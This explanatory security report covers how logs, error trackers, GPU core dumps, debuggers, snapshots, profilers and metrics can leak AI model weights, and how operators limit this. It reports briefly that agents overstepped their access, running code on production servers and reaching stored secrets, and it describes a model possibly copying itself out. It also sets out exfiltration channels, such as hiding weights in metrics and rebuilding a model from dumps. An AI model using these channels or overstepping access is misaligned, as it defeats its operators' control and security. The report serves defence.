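# How logs, telemetry, crash dumps and debugging tools can leak AI model weights

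## Where model weights sit and what leaves a serving system

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during training, stored in large arrays called tensors. A company that has trained a large language model often keeps the weights to itself and sells access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends text, and the company's servers run the model on it and return an answer. This answer, called the API response, is the output the company intends to release. The same servers also produce logs, performance figures, error reports and, when a program crashes, copies of its memory. Engineers need this data to keep the service running, and it regularly goes to other machines, teams and companies. *Side output* means any data that leaves the serving system other than an API response.

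Weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research institute RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the report's lead author added that a thief can run the model outside the company's monitoring and train away its built-in refusals.

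### The path of a request

A server has to load a model's weights before it can answer requests, and the stored copy may be encrypted. The documentation of vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, includes a command that downloads the weights from an Amazon storage bucket, with an option that names the file containing the decryption key. vLLM's loader code reads that key into the server process and passes it to the decryption routine, so for a time the process holds both the key and the readable weights.

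Frontier models take up terabytes, while a GPU (graphics processing unit, the chip that does the arithmetic) has tens or hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so the operator splits the model across several GPUs. vLLM saves each piece, or shard, as a separate file, and Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* lists the setting that splits the model across a machine's GPUs. The weights share GPU memory with activations (the intermediate values the model computes for a request) and a cache of results for the text so far.

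When a request arrives, the serving software turns its text into tokens. The GPUs pass these through the model's layers, multiplying them by the weights at each step, and the last layer gives a score for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. The weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the server runs, even between requests.

Ordinary encryption protects model weights in storage and in transit, but they must be unencrypted while the chip computes. For this reason, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending frontier models against states, calls for tamper protection on the chips. The machine's owner may also be able to read the weights. According to *Security Model*, the AI company Cohere's document about its own hosted service, an infrastructure provider can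 read anything in host memory unless the operator uses confidential computing (hardware isolation that shuts out the machine's owner).

### What else leaves the machine

The table lists the main side outputs and their usual recipients. Practices differ between companies, and one bad setting can make a normally harmless output dangerous.

| Side output | What it is | Who normally receives it | What it normally carries |
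|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Lines of text that programs write about events | A central log store, open to engineers and security staff; often an outside monitoring company | Operating data, plus anything a programmer chose to print |
| Metrics | Numbers sampled at intervals | A monitoring system and its dashboards | Operating data; sometimes numbers derived from tensors |
| Error traces | The message and list of function calls from a failure | An error-reporting service and the developers | Function names and memory addresses; sometimes fragments of tensors |
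| Profiles | Recordings of how long each operation took and how much memory it used | Performance engineers; sometimes the chip maker | Operating data, tensor sizes, memory addresses |
| Crash dumps | A program's memory and state at the moment it failed | The server's disk, then shared storage for developers; sometimes a software vendor | Whole memory |
| Debugger sessions | Live inspection of a running program | The engineer at the keyboard | Any memory the engineer asks for |
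| Management controllers | A small separate computer in the server for remote power, console and sensors | Data-centre staff or the cloud provider | Operating data and console text |
| Hardware debug ports | Connections for reading a chip's internal state directly | Chip and server makers, repair staff | Whole memory, if the port is active |

Logs, metrics and traces that servers send automatically to monitoring systems go by the name of telemetry.

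The last column matters more than the tool's name in judging whether weights can leak. A tool that copies whole memory can copy the weights if it reaches the GPU's memory, as a GPU core dump does, or if the host's memory still holds a copy from loading. A tensor fragment is much smaller, typically a few numbers that a program printed while reporting a fault. Engineers also record numbers derived from tensors, such as the average size of a layer's values or a checksum of the weights file, to catch corruption early. One such number reveals almost nothing about the individual weights. A memory address contains no weight values, though it helps someone who can already read memory find the right region. Operating data has the least to do with the weights. Red Hat describes its server's built-in metrics as covering request latency, token throughput and resource use.

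### Accidental and deliberate leaks

The classes in the table apply only while every tool does its normal job. In an accidental leak, a tool working as designed records weights unintentionally. For example, a server crashes, the system saves its memory, and the file goes to a shared folder. In a deliberate leak, someone who controls code on the server writes weights into a side output, and the classes are then of little use. A latency figure stored as a 64-bit number can hold sixteen 4-bit weights, and the monitoring system will not reject latencies that look odd.

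Limiting engineers to narrow access does not protect the weights by itself. RAND gives the example of code that reads out a single weight by its position, which an engineer can run repeatedly until they have every weight. An engineer can also extract all the weights by repeatedly running code that runs the model with a loss function of their choice (a formula that scores the model's output) and returns only the resulting number.

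Accidental and deliberate leaks need different defences. To prevent accidental leaks, an operator finds the tools that record tensor contents and switches them off, trims what they save, or protects the files. This is tedious, but the list of tools is finite. These measures do little against a deliberate leak, because the attacker can use any output that remains. To prevent deliberate leaks, the operator has to control which code runs alongside the weights or cap the total volume of data that leaves, and preferably do both. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a study of text compression, gives the reason for a cap: if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method.

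### How weights differ from passwords and keys

Companies have long worried about secrets in logs and dumps, mostly passwords and cryptographic keys. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes and fits on one line of a log. A one-terabyte model is about thirty billion times larger, so leaking it requires a transfer large enough for a monitoring system to detect or a bandwidth limit to stop.

The large size of a model's weights protects them less than it might seem, because a thief can compress them before sending them out. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a small open model sixteenfold with little loss of performance. Companies compress their models less because they need the compressed model to run efficiently, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with further training.

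A fragment of a model also seems worth little. RAND doubts that 1 percent of the weights is useful to anyone, but warns that 25 percent might be dangerous in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one. These are judgements rather than measurements, and RAND expects that its own may change.

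A company can cancel and replace a stolen key, but it can't revoke a stolen copy of the weights, and this difference hurts the defender most. An old crash dump containing a password is usually harmless once the password has changed, but one containing weights stays as sensitive as the model itself, which makes forgotten archives a bigger risk.

The key that decrypts the weights is much smaller than the weights, but leaking it can put them at risk. An intruder who finds the key in a log still needs the encrypted file, but any poorly guarded backup of that file is then enough. Crash dumps are better known for leaking small secrets such as keys than for leaking weights. Microsoft, for example, at first attributed the theft of one of its signing keys to a crash dump.

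### Attackers, attack vectors and security levels

An outsider may reach only the log store, perhaps with a stolen password, and not the serving machines. This intruder can read what the tools have already recorded, so the operator's main worry is accidental leaks. An insider with debugging access (the ability to inspect a running system's memory or run commands on it) can leak weights deliberately. A state intelligence service can recruit the insider, break in from outside, or tamper with the equipment before it arrives. Thiergart and colleagues also class the model itself as a form of insider threat, since it might try to copy itself out. Agents have already done some of what that would require. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, August 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had run code on 41 production servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing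 models, and had reached hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo gives the example of a company with 50 employees who can read the weights. If the company is 98 percent sure that each one won't leak them, and their choices are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent. That count should include anyone who can open a full memory dump or attach a debugger to a production server, even if the company doesn't list them as having access to weights.

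RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories, which range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in. It scored how feasible each vector is for five classes of attacker, then defined a security level (SL) to match each class:

- SL1 is for amateurs.
- SL2 is for professionals who take easy opportunities with moderate effort.
- SL3 is for cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
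- SL4 is for the standard operations of leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it.

Each level includes the measures of those below it. RAND offers the levels to calibrate expectations, not as a compliance standard. Its experts agreed much more about SL1 and SL2 than about the top two levels.

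No vector on RAND's list has logs, crash dumps or telemetry in its name. The closest is "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", by which RAND means backups, leftover training files and a researcher's temporary copy that nobody deleted. RAND cites Uber, where attackers reached user data through database backups in a less secure non-production environment. A crash dump moved from a production server to a developers' file store also fits that description.

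### RAND's rules for interfaces to the weights

At SL3, the first security level designed to stop insiders, RAND would end direct read access to the weights, even for authorised staff. It suggests three alternatives. Staff can use narrow services that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as one that takes text and returns tokens. They can run arbitrary code on a server whose total output is capped, for example below 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. Or they can work freely on an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) meets none of these conditions, because it gives full access to the weights. An ordinary debugger on a production server therefore does not meet SL3.

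RAND's example figures conflict for a one-terabyte model. A cap of 1 percent a year would allow 10 GB, and a single full memory dump from an 80 GB GPU is eight times that. RAND also suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts, which comes to 600 GB a year, or sixty times the cap. The cap is the safer of the two to keep, because RAND advises treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are.

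SL4 enforces the cap in hardware and applies it to every continuous connection out of the protected setup, with 5 percent a year as the example. Telemetry sent over those connections then counts toward the same limit as the answers to customers. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some called them very useful and cheap, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. SL4 also has a stricter rule that code running inside confidential computing hardware may output only the model's response, never the weights or their encryption key. Monitoring continues at this level, which calls for logs that nobody can edit, for instance on a separate network with a one-way link. At SL5, the operator would refuse to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical production fault.

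RAND notes only one revision, in June 2024, which added acknowledgements, corrected formatting and made one addition to the appendix on attack vectors. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), applies the same framework to research know-how, with 44 attack vectors. Size does not protect this know-how, because some insights can be picked up from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

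The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the main work developing the top level. They place every system that reads the weights directly inside a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network in a single building that runs only tested and signed code. They forbid interactive coding there. Hardware limits the outbound bandwidth so that theft would take too long even if nobody detected it, and the same limit applies to memory dumps and answers. The draft does not specify the threshold. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that legitimately cross the boundary, and they call for other controls where it isn't.

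### Known losses of weights

RAND lists one leading model, or arguably two, whose weights leaked irreversibly: Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Meta had distributed its model to approved researchers before a copy appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Neither leak came through a log, crash dump or debugger, and there appears to be no public case of weights leaking through such side outputs.

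The absence of publicly known leaks is weak evidence of safety. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. A company can also easily miss an accidental leak, because if it never checks its dumps for tensors, it has no reason to notice that someone has copied a dump.

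## What crash dumps and debuggers save, according to their documentation

Engineers open a crash dump in a debugger, a program for inspecting other programs, to find out what caused the crash. Whether the dump contains model weights depends mainly on whether the tool that created it copies GPU memory or only host memory, the memory used by the main processor (CPU).

Manuals and guides show what dump tools can do and what they do by default, but not how any AI laboratory configures its servers. A laboratory could run its own serving software with every dump switched off, or it could have left one on after fixing a bug.

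### Process dumps and kernel dumps

On Linux, an ordinary process dump begins when the CPU hits an error it can't continue from, such as an instruction that reads an address the program doesn't own. The CPU then passes control to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which by default just ends the program. According to *CUDA Core Dump* (2025), Kaichao You's guide for vLLM users, an administrator can have the kernel save the program's memory to a file first and choose where that file goes.

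A filter controls which types of memory the kernel copies into a crash dump, and programmers can mark regions for exclusion. Memory can also be dumped without a crash. AMD's debugger documentation describes a command that pauses a running program, saves its memory and lets it continue. The command skips the marked regions by default, but a setting can change this.

GPU memory lies outside a process's normal address space, according to *GPU Checkpointing* from CRIU, an open-source tool for saving and restoring Linux programs. A process dump therefore normally misses the weights on the GPU, but it can still include copies in host memory, such as one left over from loading. vLLM's sleep function also moves the weights from the GPU into host memory. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, NVIDIA measured more than 120 GiB (128 GB) in these host buffers. A process dump taken while the weights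 are there could contain the whole model, if the kernel's filter includes that type of memory.

A kernel dump records a failure of the operating system. Linux can keep a second, small kernel in reserved memory, which starts when the main one crashes and copies the machine's memory to disk or across the network. Common configurations leave out the memory of ordinary programs, mainly to keep the file small, and this excludes most copies of the weights in host memory. Without that filter, the dump includes the memory of every program on the machine and the page cache, where Linux keeps the contents of recently read files. If the server has just loaded a model, the page cache may contain parts of the weights file. A kernel dump normally does not include the GPU's own memory.

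### How a GPU core dump works

Engineers want GPU dumps because ordinary error traces can point to the wrong code. The CPU sends work to the GPU and continues without waiting, so by the time a program reports a GPU error, it may be running something else. In one vLLM bug that Kaichao You describes, the error message pointed to code that exchanges data between GPUs, but a GPU core dump showed that the error came from a function that encodes token positions.

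NVIDIA's GPUs run programs through a software platform called CUDA. NVIDIA's *CUDA-GDB*, the manual for the company's GPU debugger, and Kaichao You's guide together give this sequence:

1. A thread on the GPU accesses an address outside the program's memory. The hardware raises an exception and passes it to NVIDIA's driver.
2. Normally the driver marks the program's GPU context (its memory and state on that GPU) as unusable, and the program learns of the error later. If someone has turned GPU core dumps on, for example by setting `CUDA_ENABLE_COREDUMP_ON_EXCEPTION` to 1, the driver starts a dump.
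3. The driver collects the state of each processing unit on the GPU and then writes out the GPU's memory. The program may appear frozen until this finishes.
4. The file lands in the program's working directory, unless the operator has set another path.
5. The driver aborts the host program, which by default triggers an ordinary process dump as well.
6. An engineer opens the file in the debugger, possibly on another machine. That machine doesn't need a GPU.

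GPU core dumps are off by default. NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*, the reference for controlling dumps from inside a program, describes the default dump, once enabled, as "including all memory regions that it is able to access". Kaichao You calls a full dump impractical for large models because they occupy almost all GPU memory, so the dump would run to hundreds of GiB. A server with eight 80 GB GPUs could produce up to 640 GB. The size will often discourage engineers from taking full dumps, but it isn't a security control.

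AMD's GPUs have a similar feature. According to *amd lumi debug*, a guide for developers of the scientific simulation program OPALX, AMD's software writes a separate GPU core file after a memory fault, and Linux may also write an ordinary core file for the host program.

### Where the file goes

Many serving programs run in containers, isolated environments that the operator's software destroys when a task fails. A dump saved inside the container disappears with it, so Kaichao You suggests writing dumps to persistent storage, with the machine's name, the process number and the time in the file name. The file then remains after the program ends, perhaps for months, in a directory that other people may be able to read.

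NVIDIA lets the operator stream the dump to another program instead of writing it to a file on the server. The manual's example pipes it into a compression tool, but the same setting would accept a program that sends the data across the network. A security team that only searches production disks for dump files would miss a dump sent this way.

### Leaving memory out of the dump

An operator can shrink a GPU core dump with flags that omit particular types of memory.

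| Memory | What it holds during serving | Flag that omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Weights, activations and the cache for earlier text | `skip_global_memory` |
| Shared | Data that a group of threads is working on, sometimes small blocks of weights | `skip_shared_memory` |
| Local | Extra working data for individual threads | `skip_local_memory` |
| Constant | Function arguments and fixed values | `skip_constbank_memory` |

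Nearly all the weights are in global memory, so the first flag matters most. Kaichao You recommends all four, along with one that leaves out some program code. The resulting dump still identifies the function that failed, so engineers don't need the weights for this kind of bug. None of the flags omits registers, which hold the numbers each thread is using at that moment. Those numbers may include some weights, but even a large GPU has only tens of megabytes of registers.

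When Kaichao You wrote the guide in August 2025, NVIDIA's documentation did not list the flag that leaves constant memory out of a dump, although the software supported it. A developer on NVIDIA's forum, in the thread *Cuda core dump does not work properly when many device assert happens*, had set the other three flags. When an error triggered a dump, the driver sometimes wrote no file and sometimes wrote one that crashed the debugger. Kaichao You found that the constant-memory flag was also needed in some cases where many threads fail at once. NVIDIA's current manual includes it. Constant memory is too small to hold much of a model, so the omission exposed little, but an operator who had set every documented flag would still have saved memory they meant to leave out.

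NVIDIA's two documents also differ on the most important flag, `skip_global_memory`. According to the debugger manual, it omits global and constant memory. The NVIDIA programming reference describes it as omitting global data "that does not belong to any context". Read literally, this means the flag would leave the weights in the dump, because they belong to the serving program's context. A test in Kaichao You's later guide, *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code*, supports the manual. The test program put a small tensor in global memory, and with the flag on, the driver logged writing 0 bytes of global memory. An operator who depends on this flag can repeat the test in a few minutes.

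These flags list what to omit from a dump, which is weaker protection than listing what to keep. If an engineer forgets to list an item, or a new GPU adds a type of memory that isn't listed, the dump contains more than anyone intended, and nobody has a reason to notice because it still works for debugging. With a keep list, a forgotten item will be missing from the dump, and whoever needs it will soon report the problem.

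Settings that keep GPU memory out of a crash dump can fail in several ways, judging by NVIDIA's documentation. An older setting produced a "lightweight" dump without GPU memory, but NVIDIA removed support for it in CUDA 13.0. An operator who upgraded without switching to the newer flags would presumably get full dumps from then on. Within a program, each new set of flags replaces the previous one, so later code that sets only the compression flag would cancel an earlier request to omit memory. Environment settings also permanently override those in the program's code, according to the NVIDIA reference. Someone who can edit the server's launch configuration can therefore undo the programmers' safe choices, but a defender can also set safe values there and restrict who may change them.

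A recent option called `log_only` is the closest thing to a keep list. With it, the driver writes no dump file and logs only the exception type, the position in the program and the list of function calls. Engineers cannot inspect memory afterwards, which matters for bugs that produce wrong numbers rather than a crash.

### Dumps on production servers

Kaichao You advises against enabling GPU core dumps in production and suggests turning them on only once engineers can reliably reproduce an error, because checking for errors as GPU threads finish slows the program. NVIDIA likewise warns that the setting can slow a program even if nothing goes wrong. A well-run service is therefore less likely to have full dumps on all the time, but this is a weak safeguard. NVIDIA now has a flag that may reduce the slowdown by switching off the extra checking, though some faults then go undetected. Some bugs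 also appear only under real traffic, and an engineer investigating one has a good reason to ignore the advice.

GPU dumps don't need a crash either. With another setting, the driver opens a pipe (a channel between programs) for each process and starts a dump when someone writes to the pipe. In Kaichao You's example, a GPU function is stuck in an endless loop, and writing a megabyte of zeros to the pipe produces a dump that identifies the function. Since CUDA 12.7, an engineer with a debugger attached can also take a dump without ending the program. An insider with either kind of access could choose a quiet moment to copy a GPU's memory.

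### Attaching a live debugger

A debugger can read GPU memory without writing a dump. If an operator sets `CUDA_DEVICE_WAITS_ON_EXCEPTION`, the program runs normally until the GPU hits an error. The GPU then stops with its memory intact and waits for someone to attach a debugger. Kaichao You describes this as a way to get live data, though it takes more manual work than a dump.

Once attached, the debugger can print any variable in a CUDA program, including data in the GPU's global memory, according to the NVIDIA manual. An engineer typing commands by hand will see a handful of numbers at a time, but the debugger also supports Python scripts, and a script could read the weights one block after another. The engineer may not be logged in to the server in the usual way, because the debugger can run on another machine and connect over a network port to a small companion program that NVIDIA supplies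 for the server. Whatever the engineer prints then crosses the network as debugger traffic.

The debugger can also attach to a program that is running normally, although some Linux distributions block this by default. NVIDIA's manual suggests getting around the block by running the debugger with full administrator rights or changing a system-wide security setting, and it names the file that makes the change permanent. An engineer who makes the change permanent to fix one bug leaves the machine open to debuggers long after the bug is fixed. According to the manual, dumps work on GPUs in confidential computing mode only if the operator has turned on a developer-tools mode.

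Live debugging is easier to detect because it interrupts service. A GPU paused for a debugger can't answer requests, and a breakpoint on one GPU pauses all the GPUs running CUDA on that system. The operator's monitoring should flag a stalled copy of the model within minutes.

### Checkpoints and snapshots

Crash dumps capture weights as a by-product of recording a failure, whereas checkpoint tools copy GPU memory on purpose so that a program can stop and later resume where it left off. According to NVIDIA's introduction to its checkpoint tool, cuda-checkpoint, the tool blocks new GPU calls, waits for current work to finish, copies the GPU's memory into host memory and releases the GPU. CRIU can then save the whole program to disk, including the weights now in host memory. NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing* describes an alternative in which one program maps another program's GPU memory onto its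 own GPUs and copies it to any storage. *CRIUgpu* (2025) tested combined snapshots of CPU and GPU state on training runs of language models, including LLaMA 3, with single-GPU and multi-GPU machines.

Serving companies have a commercial reason to use such tools. A new copy of a model can take minutes to start because it has to load the weights and prepare the GPU, leaving an expensive chip idle. *NVIDIA Dynamo Snapshot* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a ready-to-serve model to shared storage and starts further copies from there. NVIDIA reports that the snapshot for gpt-oss-120b was 129 GiB and that an improved version of CRIU restored it in 15 seconds instead of 119.

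The size of a snapshot is a poor guide to its contents. Serving software reserves all spare GPU memory for its cache, so a snapshot of a model with 0.6 billion parameters took up about 190 GiB. Releasing the empty cache before taking the snapshot cut this to about 6 GiB. The smaller snapshot is faster to restore but also much easier to steal, and it still contains the weights. NVIDIA has experimented with storing the weights in a separate file, which was 74 GiB for gpt-oss-120b.

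Google Cloud sells a similar feature for programs on its servers. Its page *About GKE Pod snapshots* states that the snapshot includes data stored on the GPU, "such as model weights", and is saved in Google's general storage service. A user with the right permissions can take a snapshot whenever they want. The snapshot also captures all the program's host memory, including the key that decrypts the weights file if that key is still in memory. The snapshot therefore needs its own encryption and access rules.

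An operator knows that a snapshot contains weights and can guard it accordingly, but this is harder when there are many copies or they are kept for a long time. According to NVIDIA's manual, *Snapshotting GPU Workers*, the software can make a new snapshot for each new version of a serving setup. By default, it deletes the snapshots when the deployment is deleted, but an operator can choose to keep them. A privileged program takes the snapshots, and several servers may share the volume that stores them.

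Neither product has mature support for the largest models. NVIDIA calls its system experimental, and its support for models split across several GPUs has had little testing. Google Cloud supports snapshots of multi-GPU programs only on the L4, one of NVIDIA's smaller data-centre chips. Frontier laboratories may have built their own equivalents, but the public documentation isn't enough to tell.

### A worked example with 16 GPUs

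Suppose a model's weights take up 1 TB and the operator splits them evenly over 16 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Each GPU then holds about 62.5 GB of weights, which leaves 17.5 GB for activations and the cache. A full core dump of one GPU therefore contains a sixteenth of the model.

A large service runs many copies of the same model, called replicas. If they all split the weights in the same way, GPU number 3 holds the same piece in every replica. A thief can therefore combine dumps taken from different replicas two weeks apart, as long as the operator hasn't changed the model in between. Four different pieces make up 25 percent of the weights, the share that RAND warns might be dangerous for a mixture-of-experts model.

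Collecting the whole model from chance crashes takes longer, because later dumps often repeat pieces that the thief already has. If each dump comes from one of the 16 positions at random, the expected number needed for a full set is

16 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16) ≈ 54.

The first 16 dumps would cover about 64 percent of the weights on average. A folder that keeps every dump for a year is therefore much more dangerous than one that deletes them after a week, even if crashes are equally frequent.

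With full dumps enabled everywhere, a single failure could also trigger dumps on several GPUs, and in the worst case on all 16. GPUs that share a model often map each other's memory to exchange data quickly. Kaichao You points out that if the program on one GPU exits, that mapping becomes invalid, and another GPU that tries to use it will report an illegal memory access. Kaichao You treats these secondary faults as false alarms for debugging, but each resulting dump would contain a piece of the model.

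A thief would still have to find the weights inside each file, because a GPU core dump stores raw memory without labelling the tensors. The ordinary process dump that accompanies it by default could help, although Kaichao You found little in it that was useful for debugging GPU errors. It saves the host program's memory, which includes records of each tensor's shape and location on the GPU.

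## What logs, error traces, profilers and metrics record, and how much they could carry

A crash dump copies memory directly, but most logs, error traces, profiles and metrics consist of text or numbers that a program was written to output. A log line contains weights only if some code converted a tensor to text, so the risk of an accidental leak depends on when code does that and how many values it prints.

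### Error traces and local variables

Much of today's serving software is written in Python, and a Python program that fails normally prints an error trace called a traceback. According to the manual page for Python's *traceback* module, a traceback leaves out local variables (the values each function was working with) unless the developer turns on an option called `capture_locals`. A plain traceback therefore contains weights only if a programmer included a tensor in the error message.

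Many companies use a service that collects errors from all their servers and shows them to developers. With Sentry, one of the best known, a company installs a library in its own program, and the library reports each error to Sentry's servers, or to the company's own if it hosts the service itself. By default, each report includes a snapshot of local variables, according to Sentry's *Options for Python*. Loguru, a popular Python logging library, also shows variable values by default when it logs an exception. Its developers warn that this could put credentials in log files and advise turning the feature off in production. Loguru's default file permissions may also let other users of the machine read the log.

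A function that runs one layer of a model may well have that layer's weights as a local variable. If the function fails, the error reporter converts the tensor to text. Older versions of Sentry's library cut any text after 1,024 characters. Version 2.34.0 raised the limit to 100,000. According to a comment in the source code, the developers wanted to allow long strings such as prompts for language models, but meant to keep some limit until they had checked that removing it was safe. Since version 2.61, the library has had no limit by default. Sentry still drops any report larger than 1 MiB (about a million bytes), according to its support page *Python Truncated messages*.

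Sentry removes values whose names match a list of sensitive terms, such as "password" and "token", so it would presumably not remove a tensor called `weight`. An operator can switch off the collection of local variables, or supply a function that edits or drops each report before it leaves the server.

The key that decrypts the weights file is a bigger worry here than the weights themselves. If decryption fails while vLLM is loading the model, the error report may include the key among its local variables, and the key is short enough to fit within all of Sentry's limits. Whether the filter removes it depends on the variable's name.

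### What a printed tensor contains

Most language models run on PyTorch, a library for tensor calculations, so PyTorch's printing rules usually determine how much of a tensor appears in an error report. According to PyTorch's *torch.set_printoptions*, a tensor with more than 1,000 elements prints by default as a summary of the first three and last three items along each dimension, with four digits of precision.

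An 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix has about 67 million values. Its summary shows 36 of them (6 × 6), all from the corners. Some mixture-of-experts models store a layer's experts together in a three-dimensional tensor, and the summary of such a tensor shows 216 values (6 × 6 × 6).

These fragments never amount to a complete model. If the same error happens a million times, the log contains the same 36 numbers a million times. Suppose a model has a trillion weights in 2,000 matrices, and over the years errors print 36 numbers from every matrix. The logs would then contain 72,000 different weights, about one in every 14 million, each rounded.

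The danger comes from changing the print settings, because PyTorch's "full" profile prints every value. An engineer comparing two versions of a model might turn it on and forget to turn it off. At about 13 characters per number, the matrix above would then be nearly 900 MB of text. Sentry would drop a report that large. A tensor with 80,000 values would just fit, so leaking a trillion-weight model this way would take at least 12.5 million error reports, even if no weight were repeated. An ordinary log file may have no such limit, so a single careless print statement could write a whole matrix to it.

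After a serious GPU error, the program usually can't copy a tensor out of GPU memory to print it. So error reports that contain tensor values will mostly come from ordinary software mistakes, such as two tensors whose sizes don't match.

### The dump vLLM writes when its engine fails

vLLM has a safer way of reporting failures. When its engine stops working, it logs the server's settings, the requests it was processing and some load statistics. The code that prepares this dump replaces each PyTorch tensor with its shape, its number format and the device it was on. A comment in the code gives two reasons: to avoid exposing sensitive data, and to have some information left if the GPU software has crashed.

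The forum post *Help with vLLM crashes* includes one of these dumps from December 2025. The server had eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and ran a model with 235 billion parameters. The dump gives the folder containing the model, the length of one prompt (83,338 tokens) and the cache blocks assigned to that prompt. It contains no tensor values or prompt text. People often post such dumps publicly when they need help, so anything vLLM includes in them can become public.

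The protection depends on the type of data. vLLM's code prints lists and strings in full, so if someone converted a weight tensor to a list and attached it to a request, the code would print every weight in that tensor. Serving software has no obvious reason to do this, but an attacker might do it to steal the weights.

### Debugging options that save whole tensors

When a fault produces wrong answers without causing a crash, engineers need to see the numbers inside the model. The *MSProbe Debugging Guide* for SGLang, another open-source program for serving language models, describes a tool that captures weights, activations and the output of each layer. vLLM's *MSProbe Debugging Guide* covers the same tool for servers that use Huawei's Ascend chips. TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving library, has comparable debug settings for saving chosen tensors. An engineer has to turn these tools on, but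 they are designed to save tensor contents.

The step from a harmless setting to a dangerous one can be small. SGLang's *Environment Variables* describes a logging level for GPU functions in its software for diffusion models, which generate images and video:

- Level 0, the default, logs nothing.
- Level 1 logs the names of the functions.
- Level 3 logs tensor metadata.
- Level 5 adds statistics about each tensor.
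- Level 10 also writes snapshots of the data.

The setting covers the inputs and outputs of GPU functions. The inputs to a matrix multiplication include the weights, so level 10 could save them.

SGLang's list of launch options describes `--crash-dump-folder` as saving the requests from the five minutes before a crash. According to SGLang's monitoring guide, the option also turns on GPU core dumps on NVIDIA hardware and lets SGLang trigger them for processes that are still running when it handles a crash. The guide doesn't specify whether these dumps leave out the GPU's main memory, where the weights are. An operator who read only the list of options could turn on full GPU dumps while trying to keep a record of requests. Operators can avoid this by choosing safe GPU dump settings first, because their existing settings take precedence.

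Without that option, SGLang writes no crash dumps. It also logs no request contents by default.

Training systems have similar tools. Once activated, Amazon's SageMaker Debugger saves tensors from training jobs to a default storage bucket, according to AWS's *Configuring SageMaker Debugger to save tensors*. Tensors saved late in training could include weights close to the final ones. A company that carefully guards its official copies of the model may still give many more people access to the debugging bucket.

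Forgotten debugging settings can slow a system enough for operators to notice. vLLM's *Troubleshooting* advises users to turn off debugging variables when they have finished, because leftover settings can have this effect. One variable, which records every function call, makes token generation more than 100 times slower, so nobody would leave it on for long in a commercial service. Saving large tensors on every request would also be slow, but an option that occasionally saves one layer might go unnoticed.

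### Profilers

Engineers use profilers to find out why a model runs slowly. PyTorch's profiler records the name, start time and duration of each operation, and options add tensor shapes, function calls and memory use. Its memory snapshots list the size and address of each block of GPU memory and the code that reserved it, but don't copy the block's contents. These files can reveal a good deal about a model's design, such as the number and size of its layers, but they don't contain the weights.

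An engineer may be able to start a profiler without logging in to the server. NVIDIA's Dynamo, which manages serving programs across many machines, accepts network commands to start and stop PyTorch's profiler on a running SGLang worker. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Guide*, commands sent through the same interface can also replace the model's weights. An operator therefore has to restrict access to the interface even if the profiles are harmless.

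NVIDIA's Nsight Compute is the main exception among profilers, because it may copy GPU memory. It measures a single GPU function in great detail, but the hardware can count only a few kinds of event at a time, so the tool runs the function several times. Because each run has to start from the same data, Nsight Compute saves memory the function might change and restores it before the next run. It keeps the copy on the GPU if there is room and otherwise moves it to host memory. A serving program leaves little GPU memory free, so the copy is more likely to end up in host memory.

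The profiler's copy of memory is temporary, and the finished report contains measurements rather than the saved memory. Weights could still leak if the program crashed during profiling and the operating system saved the program's host memory. Some protected systems avoid this risk by disabling the hardware counters that this kind of profiling needs.

### Metrics and histograms

GPU health metrics include temperature, power use, the amount of memory in use and the number of memory errors. None of these contains tensor values. Training dashboards often also plot histograms of the weights, which count how many values in a tensor fall into each range. A histogram with 64 ranges reduces a matrix of 67 million values to 64 counts. Shuffling the weights would not change the histogram, so a thief would learn almost nothing from it about which weight goes where.

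Metrics can carry much more if an attacker controls the code that reports them. Suppose 1,000 servers each report 1,000 metrics every 15 seconds, and each metric is a 64-bit number, which takes up 8 bytes. If the attacker replaced all these numbers with pieces of the weights, the metrics would carry

1,000 × 1,000 × 8 bytes ÷ 15 seconds ≈ 533 KB per second,

or about 46 GB a day. A 1 TB model would take 22 days. Replacing every metric would ruin the operator's dashboards, so a careful thief would use fewer of them and take longer. Metrics can also have text labels, which hold more than 8 bytes. SGLang has an option that accepts custom labels from incoming requests, and the operator lists which label names to allow.

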